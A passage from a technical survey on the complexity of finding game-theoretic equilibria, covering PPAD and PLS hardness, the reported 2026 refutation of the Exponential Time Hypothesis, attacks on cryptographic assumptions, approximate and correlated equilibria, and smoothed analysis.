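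A toy version shows why a solution must exist. Four points form a ring, and each is either marked or unmarked. Two neighbours are known to be unmarked, and the task is to find another pair of neighbours that match, meaning both are marked or both are unmarked. Each pair's score is 1 minus its number of marked points, and the pairs have alternating signs around the ring, with the known pair positive. Every point belongs to one positive and one negative pair, so the signed scores add up to 0. The known pair contributes 1, so the other three must add up to −1. At least one of them therefore has a nonzero score, which means its points match. The argument that End-of-Line always has a solution adds up positive and negative scores in the same way.

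The toy version is easy because a random pair agrees half the time. In the real construction, large overlapping sets of points replace the pairs, and the random function gives each point one of many labels. A set is a solution if no label occurs on it exactly once, which is very unlikely for any particular set. The sets overlap so that a few queries can reveal most of the labels on only a few sets, so a solver almost always depends on luck for the rest.

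For the intersection of PPAD and PLS, Fleming and colleagues pair these End-of-Line instances with Bitansky and Gerichter's hard PLS instances, and the task is to solve either one. Anyone who could solve such pairs could solve one of the two kinds of instance alone, by generating an instance of the other kind to complete the pair.

Fleming and colleagues prove that, with a random oracle, polynomially many queries are enough to solve instances of UEOPL, although the computation between queries may be long. So this proof that PPAD is hard, unlike the earlier ones, can't work by showing that UEOPL is hard. If somebody found a polynomial-time algorithm for all of UEOPL, as now exists for mean-payoff games, at least one assumption behind each of the earlier proofs would be false, but the new result would still hold.

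The result is still about an idealised function. A solver can inspect the program of a real hash function, and Fleming and colleagues point out that hardness in the black-box model doesn't generally carry over to that case. Nobody knows whether the existence of one-way functions, the most basic assumption in cryptography, makes any of the standard classes of total search problems hard.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

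3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) stated that every algorithm for it takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, the algorithm handles clauses of any fixed size, and even counts the satisfying assignments, in time

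2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the formula.

The reductions that prove completeness for PPAD, PLS and their intersection don't assume that any problem is hard, so they hold even if ETH is false. The new algorithm also takes superpolynomial time, so it doesn't place any of these classes in polynomial time.

A separate hypothesis, called ETH for PPAD, does concern exponential running times. It states that End-of-Line takes at least

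2^(n / (log n)^c)

steps for some constant c, where n is now the size of the circuits. Aviad Rubinstein used it in 2016 to argue that finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions each takes about N^(log N) steps, even for some constant ε.

The new algorithm does speed up End-of-Line. We can write "x is an end of a path other than the known source" as a formula with one variable for each gate in a few copies of the circuits. This formula has O(n) variables, so the algorithm can test whether it has a solution, and we can then find a solution by fixing the bits of x one at a time. The total time is again 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). A version of the hypothesis requiring 2^(cn) steps would therefore be false.

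The algorithm does not refute the usual version of ETH for PPAD, which allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of any fixed power of log n. The algorithm reduces it by a factor of less than √log n. With logarithms to base 2 and no hidden constants, the exponent is still n when n = 65,536, and falls to n/2 only when n = 2^256. A running time of 2^(n^0.99) would refute the hypothesis, because it reduces the exponent by a factor of n^0.01, which grows faster than every fixed power of log n.

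Rubinstein's bound has the same slack. His games have roughly N = 2^(√n) actions, so N^(log N) = 2^((log N)²) is roughly 2^n. He states the bound only up to lower-order terms in the exponent.

If the circuits have many more gates than the node names have bits, the algorithm may not help. With 100-bit names and circuits of 10,000 gates, the formula has over 10,000 variables, while trying every node takes only 2^100 steps. The same is true of the travelling salesman problem, according to the blog post, because its translation into 3-SAT needs too many variables for the new method to be useful.

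The new algorithm also refutes ETH for randomised algorithms, so one hardness result now rests on a false assumption. Bitansky and Gerichter had shown PLS to be hard under that form of ETH together with an assumption about bilinear groups, which are used in public-key cryptography. PLS may still be hard, and their proof with a random oracle doesn't use ETH.

### Attacks on the cryptographic assumptions

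The table lists the main results for PLS and the intersection, and what each takes for granted.

| Assumption | Shown to be hard | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way permutations | PPAD ∩ PLS | Hubáček and Yogev |
| Random oracle and repeated squaring | PPAD ∩ PLS | Choudhuri and colleagues |
| LWE and repeated squaring | PPAD ∩ PLS | Bitansky and colleagues |
| Bilinear groups and randomised ETH (now false) | PLS | Bitansky and Gerichter |
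| Random oracle | PLS | Bitansky and Gerichter |
| Random oracle | PPAD ∩ PLS | Fleming and colleagues |

Breaking one of these assumptions would remove a reason to believe that equilibria are hard to find, but it wouldn't provide an algorithm for finding them.

LWE has attracted the most attention. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of it in quasipolynomial time. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Anthropic reported no improved attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

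The hardness results for PPAD use ordinary, unstructured LWE, so the attack doesn't affect them. Those that also need repeated squaring to be slow never applied to quantum computers, because Shor's algorithm factors N efficiently and the factors provide a shortcut. In 2025, Chen, Freitag, Jin and Wichs used LWE to build proofs for every polynomial-time computation, with a second valid proof of the same result being infeasible to find. The slow computation therefore no longer has to be repeated squaring.

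The refutation of ETH has also led to attacks that run on ordinary computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's direction, applies the new method to LWE with binary secrets. The attack takes 2^(O(s/√log s)) steps, where s is the size of the encoded problem, and would become useful only for astronomically large inputs. Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum published a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, as kjfriedo reported in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. Their algorithm is relevant to PPAD because a 2023 hardness proof for PPAD relies on the Diffie–Hellman problem, which is easy if discrete logarithms are.

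Neither attack is fast enough to refute the assumptions. Most of the proofs assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists. Some use the stronger assumption of subexponential hardness, which requires every attack to take at least 2^(n^c) steps for some c > 0. A running time of 2^(n/√log n) is also consistent with this assumption, since it is far larger than 2^(√n).

AI systems have had more success against schemes built on such assumptions. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, reports that AI agents found failures in eight published constructions, including a commitment scheme that lets the sender open a sealed message as any message. Each failure came from a flaw in the construction and did not break the underlying assumption. The hardness results for PPAD are also constructions, so an error in the proof of one could invalidate that result even if LWE is as hard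 as people believe.

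## What can still be computed, and what hardness says about play

Players in a potential game can often reach an approximate equilibrium quickly, even if the complete problems in PPAD ∩ PLS have no efficient algorithm. The hardness proofs for mixed equilibria all concern computing an equilibrium exactly or with exponentially small error.

### Moving only for a gain of at least ε

In an identical-interest game with payoffs between 0 and 1, players who switch only for a gain of at least ε reach a pure ε-equilibrium within 1/ε switches. For ε = 0.01, this takes at most 100 switches, however many players there are. For ε = 2^(−50), the bound is about 1.1 quadrillion switches, and a computer making a million switches a second would take about 36 years to make that many. An efficient algorithm for an ε this small would have to run in time polynomial in log₂(1/ε), which is 50 here.

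In other potential games, the number of switches is at most the range of the potential divided by ε. If every player's payoff lies between 0 and 1, the range is at most n, the number of players, because we can turn any profile into any other by changing one player's action at a time, and each change alters Φ by at most 1. This gives a bound of n/ε. For a congestion game with n players, m resources and a largest delay of c_max, Roth gives the bound n·m·c_max/ε, which is polynomial only if c_max/ε is. If delays can reach 2^100, even an ε of 1 is very small relative to c_max.

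When ε is large, play can stop well short of an exact equilibrium. Suppose all payoffs in the Max-Cut triangle with weights 3, 2 and 1 are divided by 6, so that they lie between 0 and 1. When a is alone on one side, the payoff is 4/6, and c could raise it to 5/6 by moving. That gain is about 0.17, so with ε = 0.2 play stops there. In the hard games, the weights differ by exponentially large factors, and players whose edges are all light can never gain as much as 0.01. In Babichenko and Rubinstein's congestion game, every part of the payoffs except imitation has a tiny weight, so at a 0.01-equilibrium the circuit players may all be choosing the wrong actions.

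### General games are hard even for a constant ε

Without a potential, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some constant ε, even if every player has two actions and interacts with at most three others in pairwise games (surveyed in Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*). If each pairwise game had common payoffs, n/ε switches would be enough to reach an ε-equilibrium.

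For two-action graphical games, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of a few neighbours, the exact threshold for hardness is ε = 1/2. If every player flips a fair coin, each earns the average of their two actions' payoffs, so switching gains at most 1/2 and the result is a 1/2-equilibrium. Finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2.

For two players with n actions each, an algorithm due to Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in quasipolynomial time for any fixed ε > 0. Take any equilibrium (x, y) and draw k actions at random from each strategy. Let x′ and y′ play each drawn action in proportion to how often it was drawn. If k is larger than 2 ln(4n)/ε², then with positive probability, switching the opponent to the sampled strategy changes every action's expected payoff by at most ε/2. The actions in x′ are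 best replies to y, so against y′ they are at most ε worse than the best action, and the same holds for y′ against x′.

Some ε-equilibrium therefore consists of two lists of k actions, and the algorithm tries all pairs of lists. For a fixed ε, there are n^(O(log n)) pairs. The method is impractical, since k is already about 1,200 for 100 actions and ε = 0.1. But its running time nearly matches the lower bound that *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves assuming ETH for PPAD.

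Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. For two players, the best guaranteed error fell from about 0.339 in 2008 to 1/3 in 2023 and 0.310 in 2026. For k players, a simple method guarantees an error of at most 1 − 1/k, which approaches 1 as k grows. Deng and colleagues show that, under ETH for PPAD, for every constant ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of at most ε.

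The reduction builds a game with payoffs of 0 and 1 in which the players' average payoff is close to 0 at every profile. If a profile doesn't reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, every player has a deviation that earns nearly 1. At a 0.99-equilibrium, not every player can gain that much, so the profile must reveal such an equilibrium. By contrast, in an identical-interest game with payoffs between 0 and 1, players who move only for a gain of 0.99 stop after at most one switch.

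### The PCP theorem for PPAD

In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. In 2016, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that finding one remains PPAD-hard even if the condition is relaxed so that a small constant fraction of players can gain any amount. They named the conjecture after the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem for NP. One form of that theorem is that it is NP-hard to tell a satisfiable formula from one in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses.

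*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) defines an (ε, δ)-weak equilibrium as a profile where at least a fraction 1 − δ of the players can each gain at most ε by changing strategy alone. A conjecture states that for some positive constants ε and δ, finding one is PPAD-hard in games between pairs of players. OpenAI proved this conjecture in the October 2026 release, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

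"Quasilinear" means that the reduction enlarges an instance by little more than a constant factor. If End-of-Line takes about 2^n steps, a reduction that squares the instance size proves a lower bound of only about 2^(√m) for games of size m, whereas a quasilinear reduction proves one of nearly 2^m. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* had to assume both the PCP conjecture and ETH for PPAD to get such a bound, but now only ETH for PPAD has to be assumed.

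The theorem also makes several conditional results unconditional. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) showed that, if the conjecture holds, finding market prices at which buyers get nearly optimal bundles is PPAD-hard for a small constant error. It also showed that hardness for a broad class of such markets would imply the conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) uses the conjecture to prove hardness at a constant error for a scheme that assigns goods by lottery, where participants buy chances with artificial money.

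The constants can't be very large. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) studies the circuits with cycles that many PPAD-hardness proofs use. Finding values that satisfy every gate up to an error ε is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and takes polynomial time for ε of 1/6 or more. If more than a fifth of the gates may fail completely, the problem takes polynomial time for every constant ε.

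In a potential game with payoffs between 0 and 1, n players who switch strategies one at a time, and only to gain more than ε, reach an ε-equilibrium within n/ε switches. So if finding an ε-equilibrium of these games were PPAD ∩ PLS-hard for some constant ε, every problem in PPAD ∩ PLS could be solved in polynomial time.

### Absolute and relative gains

So far ε has measured the absolute gain from switching, but the gain can also be measured relative to the player's own cost. A pure profile is an α-approximate equilibrium if switching cannot reduce any player's cost by a factor of more than α. A player who can lower their cost from 0.003 to 0.001 gains only 0.002, which is within an additive error of 0.01, but the switch reduces their cost by a factor of 3.

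The problem stays hard with relative error. Skopalik and Vöcking proved in 2008 that finding an α-approximate pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete for every constant α. Giannakopoulos (2023), in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*, notes that improving moves can also take exponentially long to reach such an equilibrium. The bound for additive error doesn't carry over because a player with a tiny cost can halve it while barely changing the potential.

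In 2011, Caragiannis, Fanelli, Gravin and Skopalik gave an algorithm for games whose delays grow linearly with the number of users. It finds a pure profile where no player can reduce their cost by a factor of more than 2 + ε by switching strategies, in time polynomial in the numbers of players and resources and in 1/ε. The algorithm groups players by the size of their costs and settles the groups with the largest costs first, so later moves by players with smaller costs have little effect on them. For delays that are polynomials of degree d, the factor is d^(O(d)). Skopalik and Vöcking's hard games must therefore have steeper delays when α is large, unless every problem in PLS can be solved in polynomial time.

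The routing games that Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan proved hard have delays proportional to the number of drivers. An algorithm can therefore find routes for these games on which no driver could cut their delay to much less than half, but finding an exact equilibrium, even a mixed one, is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS.

### Matroid games

Ackermann and colleagues proved that players in matroid congestion games quickly reach an exact pure equilibrium. Their proof uses only the ranks of the delays, so the result holds however large the delays are.

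| Server | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 (rank 1) | 10 (rank 3) | 1,000,000 (rank 5) |
| Second | 5 (rank 2) | 100 (rank 4) | 2^100 (rank 6) |

If all three players start on the second server, Rosenthal's potential computed from the ranks is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. It falls to 7 when one player moves to the first server and to 6 when another follows. Then nobody wants to move. Each switch lowers the potential by at least 1, so there can be at most 12 switches, even with a delay of 2^100.

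Ranks don't work for paths through a network, because a path with a lower total delay can have a higher sum of ranks. Suppose a driver switches from three links with delays 1, 2 and 100 to three with delays 30, 31 and 32, and these are the only delays. The total delay falls from 103 to 93, but the sum of the ranks rises from 9 to 12. In a matroid, a player can make any best response by exchanging one resource at a time without ever increasing a delay, so a best response that lowers the total delay also lowers the sum of the ranks.

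Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues show that a pure perfect equilibrium can also be found in polynomial time if all players in a matroid game have the same strategies. But in some potential games, best responses reach a Nash equilibrium quickly and take exponentially long to reach a perfect one, while in others the reverse is true.

### Slightly perturbed payoffs

Smoothed analysis is meant to explain why local search usually stops quickly in practice. An adversary chooses the game, and small independent random noise changes its numbers. We then ask how long the search takes on the noisy game. A parameter φ bounds the probability density of each number, so a larger φ means less noise.

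A short calculation shows why noise helps in local Max-Cut. Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices and at most ten edges at each vertex. A vertex's gain from moving depends only on which of its neighbours are on its side, so there are at most 1,000 · 2^10 possible gains, or about a million. If the noise spreads each weight evenly over an interval of width 0.01, then φ = 100, and a given gain lies between 0 and 10^(−10) with probability at most 10^(−8). The chance that any of the million gains does is therefore at most about 1%. If none does, every improving move adds at least 10^(−10) to the weight of the cut. With at most 5,000 edges of weight at most 1, the search then stops within 5 · 10^13 moves.

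That is still a large number, but the bound grows polynomially with the graph if vertices have O(log n) edges. For such graphs, Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved that the search probably takes polynomial time. With more edges per vertex, there are too many possible gains, and some are likely to be tiny. Later proofs instead show that a long sequence of moves is unlikely to bring only tiny gains. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) lowers the bound for complete graphs from O(φ^5·n^15.1) to O(φ·n^7.83). For arbitrary graphs, *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound of φ·n^(O(√log n)), which is slightly more than polynomial.

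Noise doesn't make every kind of local search fast. In *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, Michel and Scott (2023) construct graphs on which a search that may move up to three vertices at once can take 2^(Ω(√n)) steps despite the noise. They also give new graphs on which, without noise, moving one vertex at a time takes 2^(Ω(n)) steps, whatever the rule for choosing the vertex.

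*On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) extended smoothed analysis to congestion games, with separate noise models for delays given as lists, polynomials and step functions. Giannakopoulos then showed that noise removes the obstacle to relative approximation. If players move only when they can cut their cost by a factor of more than 1 + ε, they stop after an expected number of moves polynomial in 1/ε, φ and the size of the game. With noise, extremely small delays are unlikely, so each such move lowers the potential by a reasonable amount. The bound doesn't depend on how many strategies a player has, so it also holds when the strategies are routes through a network.

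In general games, small noise can't help this much. If noise changes each payoff by at most δ, an equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the original. Finding one is PPAD-complete for two players even when δ is polynomially small, so an efficient algorithm for the noisy games would give an efficient randomised algorithm for all of PPAD. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (Attias, Dagan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of payoff computations, but only from n^(O(n)) to 2^(O(n)), ignoring a factor of log(1/ε), for a constant number of players with n actions each. This obstacle doesn't arise in potential games, because their 2δ-equilibria are easy to find when δ is polynomially small. Babichenko and Rubinstein ask whether accepting mixed equilibria could improve the smoothed bounds for network coordination games.

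### Should we expect players to reach an equilibrium?

Economists use equilibria to predict what players will do. Hardness results suggest an argument against this:

1. Players can't compute anything that an efficient algorithm can't.
2. No efficient algorithm finds an equilibrium in every game of the relevant kind.
3. So in some of these games, players will not reach an equilibrium in a reasonable time.

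Babichenko and Rubinstein ask why selfish players who act separately would converge to an equilibrium if specially designed, centralised algorithms can't find one. Roughgarden traces this kind of criticism back at least to Rabin and concludes that intractability casts doubt on an equilibrium concept's predictive power.

The case for the first premise is that if players always reached an equilibrium after polynomially many simple steps, a program that simulated them would be an efficient algorithm. This holds even for many players, since simulating n players takes only about n times as long as simulating one. But the premise concerns players who start from an arbitrary profile. Drivers, for example, may instead have inherited their habits from earlier drivers, over a longer period than any simulation could cover. If those habits form an equilibrium, nobody has a reason to leave it. The argument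 therefore has little bearing on equilibrium as a description of settled conventions, and more on new games or games whose payoffs keep changing.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the second premise. Some congestion games have exponentially long improvement paths whether or not PLS is easy. Even an efficient algorithm, such as the one for symmetric network congestion games, doesn't guarantee that selfish drivers reach an equilibrium quickly.

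One objection to the second premise is that hardness concerns the worst case. The routing games in the proofs have carefully chosen delays that no real road network would have, and the smoothed bounds suggest that small random changes to those delays would usually make the games easy. This is a good reason not to conclude that drivers in an actual city can't find an equilibrium. But anyone who makes this objection gives up the claim that players reach equilibrium in every game, and must then say which games are easy. The smoothed bounds only partly answer that, because they assume independent noise in every delay, whereas real delays may be linked, for instance when many roads follow the same design. For congestion games, Giannakopoulos's result also gives only an approximate equilibrium.

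A better reply, at least for potential games, is that nobody needs an exact equilibrium. People probably ignore gains below some small ε, and then n/ε switches are enough. This reply is much weaker in general games, where the problem can be hard even for constant ε. The PCP theorem extends the hardness to profiles where some players are far from satisfied.

Whether the reply works in potential games also depends on how people judge a gain. If drivers respond to an absolute saving, such as a minute, they settle quickly when delays are moderate. If they respond to a relative saving, such as 10% of their own travel time, they can keep switching routes for an exponentially long time in Skopalik and Vöcking's games, although noise in the delays makes this unlikely.

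Approximate equilibria are also a weaker prediction of play. With ε = 0.01, a player may choose freely between actions worth 0.500 and 0.495, and many such choices together can produce a profile unlike any exact equilibrium. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues show that even in potential games with three players, ε may have to be doubly exponentially small, such as 1/2^(2^n), before every ε-equilibrium is close to an exact one.

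### Correlated equilibria

Another reply is to predict something easier to reach, such as a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a profile of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own action, and nobody gains by disobeying. In the game where two players earn 1 for choosing different tasks, the mediator can flip a coin to decide who does which, much as a traffic light decides which drivers go first. Both players then always earn 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, where they randomise independently, each earns 1/2 on average.

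The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the profiles, so linear programming finds one when the input is a full payoff table. Related methods work for many succinct games, including congestion games with listed strategies. Roughgarden notes that complexity results support earlier arguments that correlated equilibrium is the better concept for prediction.

Players can also approach a weaker version, a coarse correlated equilibrium, without a mediator. It only requires that no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation. Players can approach it by repeating the game and gradually favouring actions that would have done well so far. With N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, standard rules of this kind keep a player's average regret, the shortfall per round against the best fixed action, below ε after about ln N/(2ε²)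 rounds, or about 350 rounds for 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1. When every player's regret is this low, the record of play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

Some conclusions about Nash equilibria survive this change. Take a congestion game where resource r has delay α_r·k with k users. Let x_r be the number of users in the profile that the players follow, and y_r the number in the profile with the lowest total delay. If every player considers switching to their part of the best profile, their delays after switching alone add up to at most

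Σ_r α_r y_r (x_r + 1) ≤ (5/3) Σ_r α_r y_r² + (1/3) Σ_r α_r x_r².

The inequality holds because y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x² for all whole numbers x, y ≥ 0. The two sums on the right are the total delays of the best profile and the current one. In equilibrium, the current total is no larger than the left side, so it is at most 5/2 times the best total. The argument uses only deviations to a fixed strategy, so after averaging over the profiles, the bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria. Babichenko and Rubinstein see the hardness of mixed equilibria as a further reason to study such bounds.

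Correlated equilibrium gives a less specific prediction than Nash equilibrium. For example, in the two-player game with payoffs of 2 at (A, A) and 1 at (B, B), every lottery between these two profiles is a correlated equilibrium.

Correlated equilibria are also hard to find in some kinds of games. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) includes a proof that exact correlated equilibria are hard to compute in games that unfold as a tree of moves. In the proof, a public coin decides whether the players play a given two-player game or a matching game with opposed interests. The matching game forces the mediator's recommendations to the two players to be almost independent, so the separate distributions of each player's recommendations form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the given game. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*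 (2026) proves hardness for games where players choose points from regions described by linear inequalities. The PCP theorem for PPAD extends that hardness to cases where the permitted error is only polynomially small.
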